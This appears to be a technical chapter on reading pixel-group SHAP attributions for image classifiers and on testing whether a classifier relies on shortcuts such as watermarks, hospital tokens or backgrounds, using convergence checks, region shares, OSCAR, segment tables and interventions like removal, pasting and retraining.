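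A Shapley value is also the difference between two weighted averages of the score, one over coalitions that include the group and one over coalitions that don't. Salvage, a 2025 method by Naouar and colleagues, changes the explainer to predict a separate number for each average, $\phi_i^+$ and $\phi_i^-$, and uses $\phi_i^+ - \phi_i^-$ as the attribution. For a partly hidden image, it adds up $\phi_i^+$ for the visible patches and $\phi_i^-$ for the hidden ones, then turns the sums into class probabilities with a softmax. Training makes these probabilities resemble the classifier's.

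Salvage also uses the current attributions to choose its training masks. Random masks often leave the prediction nearly unchanged, so the explainer learns little from them about the patches that matter. Half of Salvage's masks tend to keep the patches with the highest attributions, and the other half tend to hide them.

Naouar and colleagues tested the explainers on four datasets. The scores below are the insertion score minus the deletion score, multiplied by 100, so higher is better. In the "by rank" rows, patches appear or disappear in order of attribution. In the "by size" rows, the order is random, but patches with higher attributions are more likely to come early.

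| | Pets | ImageNette | Bone radiographs | White blood cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley, by rank | 61.1 | 40.3 | 65.3 | 57.4 |
| Salvage, by rank | 68.5 | 51.3 | 68.6 | 69.7 |
| ViT Shapley, by size | 14.7 | 6.2 | 20.6 | 7.3 |
| Salvage, by size | 26.3 | 14.9 | 25.3 | 22.6 |

Salvage did better in every comparison, but neither kind of score measures the error in the attributions. The "by rank" score depends only on the order of the patches, and the "by size" score first rescales the attributions to run from 0 to 1, so an attribution could have the wrong sign without affecting any number in the table. Naouar and colleagues did not compare the attributions with exact Shapley values. Salvage's values are also not guaranteed to approach them, because KernelSHAP's regression returns Shapley values only with squared errors and its particular weights, and Salvage uses neither.

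Another result gives some idea of the error. The $\phi_i^+$ of all patches should reproduce the classifier's prediction for the full image. On ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished classes, Salvage and the classifier were both right on 98.8% of test images. On the bone radiographs, which are either normal or abnormal, Salvage predicted a different class from the classifier on 9.5%. An auditor of a radiograph classifier would want to exclude such images, since the explainer can't be trusted to explain a prediction it fails to reproduce.

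Naouar and colleagues don't report running times, but their training settings allow a rough estimate. They trained the explainer for about 18,000 steps with 64 images per step and 32 masks per image, so the classifier had to score about 37 million partly hidden images. With the same number of queries, KernelSHAP could explain about 7,400 images at 5,000 queries each. A trained explainer is therefore worth considering for anyone who needs attributions for tens of thousands of images, or needs them instantly. The hospital plan doesn't need one because it uses only 3,200 queries.

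A trained explainer may miss rare shortcuts. If a watermark appears in only 20 of its 10,000 training images, the explainer has little data from which to learn how the watermark affects the classifier's output, and may treat it like ordinary background. Before relying on the explainer, the analyst should choose about 20 images with the suspected feature and compare the explainer's attributions with KernelSHAP's on the same patches, using enough queries to make KernelSHAP's own error small.

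### Checking that the values have settled

The attributions should sum to the full image's score minus the blank image's score, and this is usually the first thing to check. If they don't, the calculation has an error. For example, the code may have used the logit in one place and the probability in another, or taken the blank image's score from a different fill.

A correct sum is weak evidence that the individual values are accurate, because most of these methods produce the correct sum no matter how few queries they use.

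| Method | Why the sum is right from the start | How to find the remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| Random orders | The changes in each order add up to the total change | Standard error over the orders |
| KernelSHAP | The regression has the sum as a constraint | Repeated runs with different random seeds |
| Partition Explainer | Each cut only divides up a branch's credit | A much larger budget, and a different tree |
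| Trained explainer | A final correction can force it | Comparison with exact or well-converged values |

Attributions can have the correct sum without showing which parts of the image the classifier relies on. If the Partition Explainer stops after scoring only the blank and full images, it spreads the difference between the two scores evenly over the photograph, so every pixel of the horse, grass and watermark gets the same attribution. A trained explainer can be just as uninformative. ViT Shapley makes up any shortfall in the sum by adding the same amount to every patch. If its network returned 0 for each of the horse, grass and watermark, this correction would change each to 1, giving the required sum of 3.

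**Repeated seeds.** Running KernelSHAP five or ten times with different random seeds shows how much each attribution varies. The test plan should set the acceptable variation in advance, for example a standard deviation of at most 0.1 when the threshold is 0.5. This check is nearly useless for the Partition Explainer, which uses random numbers only to break ties between branches with equal priority. It will usually return the same map, with the same errors, on every run.

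Doubling the query budget can show whether the first budget was too small. With random sampling, doubling reduces the standard error by only about 30%, and the values should move by no more than the error bars allow. If the token's attribution changes from +0.8 to +0.3, the first budget was too small. For the Partition Explainer, doubling is a weak test because each further level of a balanced tree takes about four times as many queries. Quadrupling the budget or deliberately cutting the suspicious regions is better. In the example with the horse on the left, budgets of 500 and 1,000 would both give the right half 0.01, and the analyst might wrongly conclude that the value had converged.

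Sampling random orders makes it easy to compute error bars for each region. Suppose the token's credits over 50 orders average +0.7 with a standard deviation of 2. The standard error is $2/\sqrt{50} = 0.28$, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.15 to 1.25. The attribution is probably positive, but it could easily be below the threshold of 0.5. Narrowing the interval to 0.1 on either side would take about 1,540 orders, or nearly 74,000 queries per image with 49 groups. Merging the groups until there are only 12 would give exact values with 4,096 queries, but for a different game, in which the players are the merged groups.

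The best way to compare the token with a control patch is to take the difference between their credits within each order and compute the standard error of the mean difference. Both credits come from the same orders, so their errors aren't independent, and separate error bars can make the comparison look more or less certain than it is.

When the test uses the median over many images, each image's attribution can have more error. Suppose the token's true attributions vary between 200 radiographs with a standard deviation of 0.5. If they are roughly normally distributed, their median has a standard error of about 0.044. Adding a random error of 0.28 to each attribution raises this only to 0.051, so using extra queries for more radiographs is usually better than using them for more orders.

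Taking the median over many photographs reduces only random errors. If the Partition Explainer fails to separate a watermark from the grass beside it in one photograph, it will probably fail in similar photographs too, and the median will be wrong in the same direction.

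## Reading sign and magnitude

The watermark in the horse photograph has an attribution of +2.5, which is its average effect on the "horse" logit when it replaces the fill. This doesn't mean that watermarks raise the "horse" logit in other photographs, or that this one raises the logit for any other class. A different fill could reverse the sign.

### Positive, negative and near zero

According to *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* (2024), a negative attribution indicates that removing the pixel would increase the class probability. This is usually right, but a Shapley value averages over many coalitions, and the full image is only one of them. Suppose an image has two regions, a horse and the background, and the background adds 3 to the score when the horse is hidden but subtracts 1 when the horse is visible. The background's attribution is the average, +1, yet hiding it in the full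 image raises the score by 1.

Hiding the negative regions in the full image and recomputing the score is therefore a useful check. *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020) did this for its own attribution method and found that the classifier's confidence rose as the negative evidence was removed. In the horse photograph, hiding the grass raises the score from 3 to 4, which agrees with the grass's attribution of −1.

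A region can also get a negative attribution because it lacks an expected feature. *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* (2024), which uses layer-wise relevance propagation, points out that something else is always in the missing feature's place. A horse's flank might get a negative attribution for "zebra", but the number doesn't show whether the classifier responds to the brown fur or to the lack of stripes.

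Near-zero attributions are harder to interpret. The classifier may ignore the region, or the region may look like the fill, duplicate other regions or contain effects that cancel. Its effect may also change sign depending on what else is visible. Such sign changes can be detected from the standard deviation of the region's contributions, which is zero if the classifier ignores the region.

### When a negative region supports another class

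The grass has an attribution of −1 for "horse". To find out whether it supports "cow" instead, the analyst should compute its attribution for the "cow" logit with the same groups and fill. There are several possibilities:

| Grass's attribution for "cow" | "Horse" minus "cow" | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | −3 | The grass supports "cow" and lowers "horse" |
| 0 | −1 | The grass lowers "horse" without supporting "cow" |
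| −1 | 0 | The grass lowers both equally and doesn't affect the choice between them |
| −3 | +2 | The grass favours "horse" over "cow", despite its negative value for "horse" |

Each query returns the logits for all classes, so if "cow" is not the rival, the analyst can look for the class with the highest attribution for the grass without querying the classifier again.

Probabilities don't distinguish these cases. They sum to 1 for every coalition, so a region's attributions for all the classes' probabilities sum to zero:

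$$\sum_c \phi_i^{(c)} = 0.$$

A region that lowers one class's probability therefore has a positive attribution for at least one other class, even if it contains no evidence for that other class. With only two classes, the two maps differ only in sign.

### Colour scales and absolute values

Plotting software often scales each heatmap to its own largest value. If the watermark gets +2.5 in one photograph and +0.05 in another, and has the largest value in both, it appears in the same dark colour in both heatmaps. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) recommends using one scale for the whole set of images, with its limit at the 99th percentile of all values so that a few outliers don't make the rest look pale.

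This limit can be too low for small artefacts. A hospital token of 20 by 10 pixels covers only 0.4% of a 224 by 224 image, so its pixels may all be above the 99th percentile. An attribution of +5 would then have the same colour as one of +2. Printing each region's attribution next to the map is safer.

White should also stand for zero. If the colours run from −1 to +2.5 with white in the middle, white means +0.75, and a region with a value of +0.5 appears in the colour for negative values. A scale from −2.5 to +2.5 avoids this.

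Many heatmaps show only absolute values, so the grass at −1 looks the same as a region at +1. *SmoothGrad* (2017) gives a reason for doing this with gradients. A dark ball on a bright background has a negative gradient for "ball" and a white ball on a dark background has a positive one, although both are evidence for a ball. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) planted known triggers in images and found that all three gradient-based methods did better with absolute values on every dataset.

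This reason doesn't apply to pixel-group SHAP, because a gradient measures how the score would change if a pixel became brighter, while a SHAP value measures the effect of showing the region instead of the fill. A shortcut hypothesis predicts whether the feature raises or lowers the score, so the sign of the SHAP value helps test it.

### Four scores for a region

To compare regions, analysts often turn attributions into shares. Let $R$ be a region made up of whole pixel groups, and let $A_R$ be its area as a percentage of the image. Four scores are in common use:

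$$\text{signed share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} \phi_i}{\sum_i \phi_i}, \qquad \text{positive share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} \max(\phi_i, 0)}{\sum_i \max(\phi_i, 0)},$$

$$\text{absolute share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} |\phi_i|}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}, \qquad \text{attribution per unit area} = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} \phi_i}{A_R}.$$

*Lost in Context* (2024) uses the signed formula to divide attribution between an object and its context. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) uses the positive share, and *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) uses the absolute share. *Global Saliency* (2019) uses an artefact's attribution per pixel.

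In the horse photograph, the attributions are 1.5, −1 and 2.5. Suppose the horse covers 50% of the image, the grass 45% and the watermark 5%.

| Score | Horse | Grass | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed share (total 3) | 50% | −33% | 83% |
| Positive share (total 4) | 37.5% | 0% | 62.5% |
| Absolute share (total 5) | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Attribution per 1% of the area | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.50 |

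The horse's object share is 50%, 37.5% or 30%, depending on the formula. All three are correct, so an object share can't be interpreted without its formula. Different scores can also have the same name. For example, *Attribution Through the Decoder* contains two measures called "attribution mass ratio" and warns readers not to compare them.

**Signed share** is the percentage of the total difference between the blank and full images that came from a region. It can be negative or exceed 100%, and it is unreliable when the total is near zero. If the grass had −3.9 instead of −1, the total would be 0.1 and the horse's share would be 1,500%, even though the horse's attribution would be unchanged.

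**Positive share** measures how much of the evidence for the class lies in a region. It leaves out the grass, and it is undefined if every attribution is negative. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* sets it to zero in that case, but this lowers the average over a dataset. For a shortcut check, it is better to leave such images out and report how many there were.

**Absolute share** shows where the most influential regions are, whether they count for or against the class. *Attribution Through the Decoder* uses this measure because the paper tests whether methods find the right place. It can show whether the background matters, but not whether the background supports a given class.

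Attribution per unit area helps to find small artefacts because it measures a region's contribution relative to its size. The watermark's value is about 17 times the horse's. But a small region can have a high value and still contribute little in total. For example, a speck covering 0.1% of the image with an attribution of +0.05 has the same value per unit area as the watermark.

The positive and absolute shares also depend on how finely the analyst divides the background. If the grass and the watermark form one group, that group gets +1.5 and the horse's share is 50% by all three formulas. Sampling error also distorts these two shares. Suppose the horse has +1.5 and the background consists of 40 irrelevant groups, each with a random error of standard deviation 0.05. The absolute errors add up to about 1.6, so the background gets just over half of the absolute total, even though the classifier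 doesn't use it. Its positive share is about 35%. The signed share is less affected because the errors largely cancel when summed.

### Why no threshold works for every classifier

The object share leaves out the score of the blank image, which can determine whether the classifier needs the shortcut. A share above, say, 70% therefore doesn't guarantee that the classifier is sound. In the example below, the output is the "horse" logit minus the "cow" logit, and each region has the same effect whatever else is visible.

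| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the blank image | −9 | −5 |
| Horse | +8 | +5.5 |
| Background | +2 | +4.5 |
| Score of the full image | +1 | +5 |
| Horse's share | 80% | 55% |
| Score without the background | −1 ("cow") | +0.5 ("horse") |

Classifier A has the higher object share, but it gets the photograph wrong without the background. Classifier B gets it right.

The share also depends on how the pixels are grouped, what replaces hidden pixels, the size of the object, and any context that the designers allow the classifier to use. A score is therefore easier to interpret when compared with a reference distribution of scores from cases where the shortcut should have no effect. Three sources are useful for building this distribution.

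1. **Area.** If attribution were spread evenly over an image, each region's share would equal its share of the area. The horse covers half the picture and gets half the signed total, so its share is no higher than an even spread would give. The watermark gets 83% from 5% of the area. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) plots attribution share against region size, which makes such differences easy to see. Patches of the same size elsewhere in the image give a more realistic reference, because classifiers rarely use all regions equally.
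2. **Comparison images.** The analyst can measure the token's usual place in 200 radiographs without a token and find the 95th percentile of those attributions. Suppose it is +0.3. If the token made no difference, about 5% of the radiographs with a token would exceed +0.3. If 70% do, the token's content probably matters.
3. **Comparison classifiers.** Several networks trained without the correlation, from different random starting points, show how much the score varies between sound classifiers. If the suspect network were no different from four reference networks, it would still have the highest score of the five 20% of the time. Getting this down to 5% would take 19 reference networks. Few people can train that many, so it is best to report every network's score.

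### From one image to a dataset

The simplest summary of a feature is its average signed attribution over all images that contain it. *Global Saliency* averages an artefact's attribution per pixel over a validation set. According to the paper, this works directly for methods whose attributions sum to the change in score, as SHAP's do, but other methods need rescaling first.

Averaging shares can give a different result from averaging attributions. Suppose the horse gets 9 out of 10 in one photograph and 0.1 out of 0.5 in another. Its shares are 90% and 20%, which average 55%. Adding up the attributions first gives 9.1 out of 10.5, or 87%. The average of the shares gives both photographs equal weight, even though the classifier's score barely changed in the second one.

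An average can also hide a strong effect in a minority of images. Suppose the source tag gets +2 in 20 of 100 photographs and 0 in the rest for one classifier, but +0.4 in all 100 for another. The average is +0.4 for both, but 20 photographs exceed +0.5 for the first classifier and none do for the second. The medians are 0 and +0.4. The hospital plan requires a median of at least +0.5, so it would miss the first classifier's strong response in a fifth of the photographs. Reporting the number of photographs above +0.5 alongside the median solves this.

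Opposite signs can also cancel in an average. If a tag gets +2 in upright pictures and −2 in wide ones, with equal numbers of each, the average is zero. When Prabhakaran and colleagues summarise a class, they divide each attribution by the image's absolute total, then average positive and negative attributions separately. This would show that the tag has effects in both directions, but not which pictures have which sign.

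It therefore makes sense to look at a histogram of the attributions and then split the images by whatever the dataset records, such as hospital, patient sex, label or the position of the tag. With 20 subgroups and a 5% significance level, on average one will look unusual by chance, so any subgroup found this way needs testing on new images.

### Segment Attribution Tables

A watermark that appears in different corners of different images is hard to find by averaging heatmaps pixel by pixel. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) averages over named parts of the image instead. A segmentation model finds parts such as "eyes", "mane" and "watermark", and a table for each image lists the average attribution per pixel of each part. The method then takes the absolute value of these averages, ranks the parts within each image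 and combines the tables.

When a part appears in only some images, relative aggregation averages its SHAP values over those images, while absolute aggregation averages over all images and counts the missing cases as zero. If a watermark appears in 20 of 100 images and has a SHAP value of 0.010 in each, its relative average is 0.010 and its absolute average is 0.002. Relative aggregation is better for rare shortcuts, provided the table also gives the number of images that contain the part.

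Hinns and Martens tested the tables on photographs of zebras and horses, with a watermark in a random corner of some zebra images. They trained networks with different proportions of watermarked zebras and computed attributions with LRP-Z, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. The watermark stood out in the tables once about 15% of the zebra images had one, while test accuracy stayed fairly stable until 25%. Beyond 25%, the watermark's average rank among 12 parts improved only from about 2.3 to 1.5, but the accuracy difference between test images with and without watermarks grew from 3.6 to 50 percentage points. The rank therefore helped reveal the watermark before test accuracy changed much, but it was a poor guide to how much the predictions depended on the watermark.

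The test was also easier than a real search because Hinns and Martens told the segmentation model to look for watermarks. Small parts also have an advantage because the tables use attribution per pixel. This may partly explain why eyes ranked first when Hinns and Martens applied the tables to images of Chihuahuas, using a pretrained VGG16 and Deep Taylor decomposition, another layer-by-layer method.

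They also used Biased Action Recognition, a dataset in which each action has a typical setting in the training images, such as climbing on rock walls or diving underwater. They compared a network trained on these images with one also trained on some images from other settings. For climbing, diving and fishing, the person was more important to the second network, and the rock, water and sea were generally less important. But the person ranked first in only one of the six combinations of network and action, so the second network still relied heavily on the setting. The second network's training also included random cropping and flipping, so the extra images may not account for the whole difference.

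### Comparing region rankings across three networks

Achara and colleagues designed the hair-colour comparison described earlier for a method called OSCAR, which doesn't need named parts. It compares the suspect network with a reference network trained on balanced data and a network that predicts the attribute behind the suspected shortcut, such as gender. OSCAR has four steps:

1. Divide every image into the same regions and average the attribution in each.
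2. Rank the regions within each image.
3. Take each region's median rank over the test set, which gives one ranking per network.
4. Measure how much the suspect's ranking resembles the gender network's ranking beyond what the reference network's ranking explains.

The last step uses a partial correlation. Write $r_{TA}$ for the correlation between the suspect's ranking and the attribute network's, $r_{TB}$ for the suspect and the reference, and $r_{AB}$ for the attribute network and the reference. Then

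$$\rho = \frac{r_{TA} - r_{TB}\,r_{AB}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{TB}^2)(1 - r_{AB}^2)}}.$$

If $r_{TB} = 0.6$ and $r_{AB} = 0.5$, then $r_{TA} = 0.3$ gives $\rho = 0$, because the reference explains all the similarity. If $r_{TA} = 0.7$, then $\rho = 0.58$, so the suspect and the gender network rely on some of the same regions in a way the reference doesn't explain.

Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on networks that could use gender as a shortcut for predicting hair colour in photographs of faces, or sex as a shortcut for predicting pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in chest radiographs and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The partial correlations were 0.85 to 0.97 for faces, 0.76 to 0.92 for radiographs and 0.89 for brain scans. When they added more training images that broke the link between gender or sex and the label, the partial correlations fell, reaching about zero for radiographs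 and becoming negative for faces. Accuracy in the worst-performing subgroup rose at the same time, which suggests that OSCAR measures something related to the shortcut.

Achara and colleagues mostly used Grad-CAM, and repeated some tests with layer-wise relevance propagation and AttnLRP, a version of it for transformers. They did not test KernelSHAP values, which could go into the same procedure. Ranking the regions in each image makes networks with different attribution scales comparable, but a region with an attribution of 2.5 gets the same rank as one with 0.025 if both are highest in their images. The images must also be roughly aligned so that a region shows the same part of the face or chest each time. If regions differ greatly in size, Achara and colleagues recommend adjusting for area.

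OSCAR can also show which regions account for the correlation. Achara and colleagues used these maps to weaken shortcut regions and strengthen task regions inside the network. For ResNet-50 on faces, accuracy in the worst subgroup rose from 20.8% to 74.8%, but only to 21.1% when they shuffled the map. This is good evidence that the map located something the network used. On radiographs, accuracy in the worst subgroup rose about 4 points with ResNet-50 and fell about 1 point with InceptionV3, possibly because signs of a patient's sex are spread over much of the chest.

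### Several shortcuts in one dataset

Because OSCAR takes the median over the whole test set, it can miss a shortcut that the network uses in only some images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the three networks' rankings separately for each image, which gives every image one map of regions linked to the shortcut and another of regions linked to the task. It then sorts the images into eight groups with similar pairs of maps. The paper's preferred sorting method, non-negative matrix factorisation, lets an image belong partly to several groups.

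The experiments use five datasets, each with a planted correlation: faces (CelebA), chest radiographs (CheXpert), birds on land or water backgrounds (Waterbirds), lymph-node tissue (Camelyon17) and skin lesions (ISIC2019). The main results use layer-wise relevance propagation for ResNet-50 and AttnLRP for a vision transformer. Further tests use Grad-CAM and two transformer methods, ViT-CX and TiS.

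A single average can hide what happens within one group of faces. Of one group's ten most typical images, nine showed men and eight showed blond people, and the transformer got nine of the ten wrong. A network that had learned to associate blond hair with women would probably make these errors.

Achara and colleagues also tested whether the groups help find errors. They measured each group's error rate on half of the test images, then used these rates to choose the riskiest 20% of the other half. A random choice would contain 20% of the errors, but these contained far more:

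| Share of all errors found | CelebA | CheXpert | Waterbirds | Camelyon17 | ISIC2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 63.5% | 57.1% | 48.1% | 43.4% | 40.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 59.3% | 40.2% | 73.8% | 46.2% | 31.5% |

The groups are useful for choosing images to inspect, but this doesn't show that the maps locate the shortcuts, because the groups could also separate easy images from hard ones. The selections from two separately trained sets of networks shared only 26% to 53% of their images.

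The maps are easy to misread. A region's contribution is the product of two numbers, one for each of two networks. Each number measures how far the region's rank in that network differs from what a third network's ranking predicts. Since 1.5 × 2 and −1.5 × −2 both equal 3, a region can stand out because both networks rank it lower than predicted. Achara and colleagues warn that a positive contribution does not measure a region's importance or prove that the region causes the shortcut.

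Hiding the supposed shortcut regions gave mixed results. For ResNet-50 on chest radiographs, it narrowed the accuracy gap between the best and worst subgroups by 6 to 12 percentage points, depending on the maps used. On Waterbirds, it widened the gap by 2 to 7 points, even though the background was the shortcut. The masks could have caused some of this by making the images unlike the training images.

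Pixel-group SHAP would need a coarser grid for this kind of analysis. Achara and colleagues mostly used a 56 by 56 grid, which has 3,136 regions. At that resolution, testing 100 random orders per image on 1,000 images and three networks would take about 940 million queries, or 11 days at 1,000 queries per second. A 7 by 7 grid would take about 14 million queries, or four hours, but a small tag would then share its cell with its surroundings.

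## Confirming or refuting the shortcut

If SHAP gives the hospital token a high attribution, the classifier may rely on the token. But the attribution is an average over many partly hidden images, and classifiers that use the token in very different ways can have the same average. To settle the question, the analyst has to change the token or the training data and see how this affects the classifier's predictions.

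### Redundancy and cancellation

An image might have two pixel groups, an object and a tag, where either one alone raises the score by 4 and both together also raise it by 4. Whichever group is added first contributes 4 and the other contributes nothing, so averaging over both orders gives each an attribution of 2. Yet hiding just one of them in the full image doesn't change the score, because the other alone raises it by the same 4.

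In another game, groups A and B have the values $v(\text{none}) = 0$, $v(A) = 1$, $v(B) = 1$ and $v(A,B) = 0$. Whichever group is added first raises the score by 1 and the other lowers it by 1, so both get a SHAP value of 0. But hiding either one in the full image raises the score by 1.

With two groups, the tag's Shapley value is the average of its effect without the object and its effect next to the object:

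$$\phi_T = \tfrac12\,[v(T) - v(\emptyset)] + \tfrac12\,[v(O,T) - v(O)].$$

| How the classifier uses the tag | Effect without the object | Effect next to the object | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tag always adds 2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| The tag or the object is enough | +4 | 0 | +2 |
| The classifier needs both | 0 | +4 | +2 |
| The tag and the object cancel | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The tag has the same attribution for the first three classifiers, but removing it from the photograph lowers their scores by 2, 0 and 4. The Shapley formula gives this removal a weight of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of groups, so the attribution depends even less on it when there are more groups. For a grid of 49 cells, the weight is about 2%.

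"The classifier relies on the tag" can mean that the classifier needs the tag to get this photograph right, or that the tag can produce the prediction without the object. The plan should specify which meaning is being tested. A high attribution supports a shortcut hypothesis only if an intervention also has the predicted effect, and an attribution near zero doesn't refute the hypothesis on its own.

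*Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera) uses a quantity called the interaction to measure how two groups combine. It is the value of the pair treated as one player, minus the value of each group when the other is absent. With only two groups, this is $v(i,j) - v(i) - v(j)$, which gives −4 for the object and the tag, and −2 for A and B. A negative interaction means the attributions may hide redundancy or cancellation, but it doesn't show which.

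Sumiyasu and colleagues also tested whether the patches with the highest Shapley values work well together. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, divided each into 196 patches and revealed the patches with the highest values first. With 4% of the patches visible, accuracy was 25%. When they instead chose each patch by how much it added to those already visible, accuracy was 90%. The patches chosen this way often included some background, such as the sea around a duck, while those with the highest Shapley values were mostly on the object.

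The comparison favours their method because it directly maximises the class score. Even so, a heatmap concentrated on the duck doesn't rule out that the classifier also uses the sea.

### Removing the feature

The simplest intervention is to remove the suspected feature from images that contain it. This shows whether the classifier needs the feature when everything else is visible.

The analyst should use a different edit from the fill used for SHAP. SHAP has already scored the full image with the token hidden, at least when it scores every coalition, so using the same fill again adds no evidence and repeats any fault of that fill. An inpainting model is a reasonable choice for a small token, but someone should check the results. In *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (2024), Hinns and Martens used an inpainting model to replace the water around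 a boat with grass, and the model also changed the faces of the people in the boat and added text to the grass. They found little distortion when the region was small and the model had no prompt.

The analyst should also apply the same edit to a control patch in each image, to see how much of the change comes from the editing itself.

Removing one cue can have no effect if the classifier can rely on another in its place. In the earlier hospital example, any one of ten groups was enough to add 3 to the logit, so removing nine of them changes nothing, while removing all ten lowers the logit by 3. The analyst should therefore also remove all the suspected cues together.

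Adding noise to a region is gentler than removing it. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, added random noise to either the object or the background and measured the accuracy in each case, $a_{\text{obj}}$ and $a_{\text{bg}}$. With $\bar a$ as the average of the two, their relative foreground sensitivity is

$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{\text{bg}} - a_{\text{obj}}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1 - \bar a)}.$$

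The denominator is the largest possible gap at that average accuracy, so the score runs from −1 to 1. If accuracy is 60% with noise on the object and 80% with noise on the background, the score is $0.2/0.6 = 0.33$, which means the classifier is more sensitive to the object. For ships and birds, many classifiers were more sensitive to noise in the background. But noise, like blur, disturbs fine texture more than colour, so this test can miss a classifier's reliance on colour.

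### Pasting the feature into other images

Pasting the tag into images of another class tests whether the tag can produce the prediction without the object. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this with the source tag and an image of a Ferrari.

Adebayo and colleagues turn the idea into a number, the spurious score. Take images that don't contain feature $c$ and that the classifier doesn't assign to class $j$, the class that goes with the feature. The score is the proportion that move to class $j$ when the feature is added:

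$$\text{SC}_{c,j} = P\bigl(\hat y(x \text{ with } c) = j \;\big|\; \hat y(x) \neq j\bigr),$$

where $\hat y$ is the predicted class. If pasting a tag into 200 "healthy" radiographs changes 172 of the predictions to "pneumonia", the spurious score is 0.86.

Adebayo and colleagues call a classifier "spurious" if its score is above 0.85 for one of their planted features, and "normal" if its scores are below 0.1 for all of them and for every class. These cut-offs suit classifiers trained on data with a deliberately planted shortcut. A real shortcut may well score between these cut-offs, because the classifier usually uses other evidence too.

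The score also misses effects that are too small to change the prediction. Suppose pasting the tag adds 3 to the "pneumonia" logit, but every test image starts at −4. No prediction changes, so the spurious score is 0, even though the tag makes the predicted odds of pneumonia about 20 times higher. Reporting the median change in the logit alongside the score reveals these effects.

A pasted tag may affect the classifier by covering something important or by adding sharp edges, regardless of what the tag shows. To check for this, the analyst can shuffle the tag's pixels and paste the resulting patch in the same place at the same size. Both should be pasted where real tags appear, since the classifier may have learned the tag together with its position.

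Removal and pasting can give different results because they measure different effects. If the classifier needs both the horse and the tag, pasting the tag onto a car doesn't raise the horse score, but removing it from a horse picture lowers the score. If either one is enough, pasting the tag onto a car raises the horse score, but removing it from a horse picture has no effect.

### Swapping backgrounds

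A background is too large to remove without making the picture unnatural, so it is better to replace it with another background. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, did this for nine broad ImageNet classes, such as dogs, insects and vehicles. They cut out the objects and put them on backgrounds from other images, either of the same class or of a random one. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between the two:

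$$\text{background gap} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{same class}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{random class}}.$$

These are their results for ResNet-50 with two sets of training data:

| Training data | Original images | Same-class background | Random-class background | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points |
| The nine classes only | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 points |

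The same-class images are an essential control. For the network trained on all of ImageNet, accuracy fell by 13.9 points when the background was replaced with another of the same class, partly because of imperfect cutting and pasting. Comparing the original images with the random-class ones would give a difference of 19.9 points, more than three times the background gap.

The background gap measures reliance across a dataset, but it doesn't show which part of the background matters or which photographs it affects. The gap can also be small when the background has a large effect on the logits but the object usually determines the class. To test the suspicion about wolves and snow, the analyst could put each wolf on snow from another wolf photograph and then on grass, and compare the "wolf" minus "dog" logit between the two versions.

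### Retraining without the correlation

The other interventions show how an existing classifier reacts to edited images. Retraining tests whether the correlation in the training data causes those reactions.

Xiao and colleagues trained a network on images whose backgrounds came from a randomly chosen class. On such images, it was 17.3 percentage points more accurate than a network trained on the original images. On images with only a background, it got about 15% right, barely above the 11% expected from guessing. The correlation between background and class in the original images was therefore a major reason the network trained on them relied on backgrounds. The network trained on random backgrounds was less accurate on ordinary photographs, where the background is often a useful clue.

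The retrained classifier is a new network, so it can't show why the original made a particular prediction. If retraining also changes the amount of data or the balance between classes, either change could explain a difference between the two networks. A network trained on pasted objects might also learn to use the cut edges.

Retraining only once is also risky. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof applies whenever equally good models rank the features differently. Its examples are tree ensembles and the lasso, a form of linear regression, but two equally accurate radiograph classifiers could also differ in whether they rely more on the token or on some other mark of the hospital.

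### Counting changed predictions

Testing one feature at a time requires a suspect. Counterfactual frequency tables, proposed by Hinns and Martens, can help to find one. As with their Segment Attribution Tables, a segmentation model names the parts of each image. The method then edits one part at a time and records whether the predicted class changes. For the label $l$, the count is

$$\text{CoF}(l) = \sum_{x}\sum_{j} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\text{part } j \text{ of image } x \text{ has label } l \text{, and editing it changes the class}\bigr].$$

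Hinns and Martens applied this to a network trained on the Biased Action Recognition dataset, where the training images of climbing show people on rock walls. The network was right on 99.43% of the training images but only 21.41% of the test images, which show other settings. When they blurred parts of the climbing images, rock accounted for 46.2% of the changed predictions and trees for 11.7%. They could compute these percentages from the training images alone, so they would have revealed the problem without test images from new settings.

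A rare feature can seem unimportant when its effect is measured across all images rather than only those that contain it. In another experiment, Hinns and Martens added watermarks to 10% of the horse images in a dataset of horses and zebras. Editing the watermark changed the prediction in only 1.2% of all training images, compared with 5.3% for trees and 4.6% for grass. But among images where the segmentation model had found a watermark, editing it changed 24.5% of predictions, the highest rate for any part. Banners were just behind at 23.8%, so these rates alone would not have been enough to single out the watermark.

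The comparison between parts is also uneven, because Hinns and Martens inpainted the watermarks but blurred everything else. Counterfactuals are always correct, as they argue, in the sense that the prediction really does change, but the edit itself may be the cause. When they replaced water with grass in photographs of rowing boats, the prediction changed in about 70% of cases. This could be because the water was gone, or because the classifier treated the grass as evidence for another class. Replacing the water with different water would help to separate these explanations.

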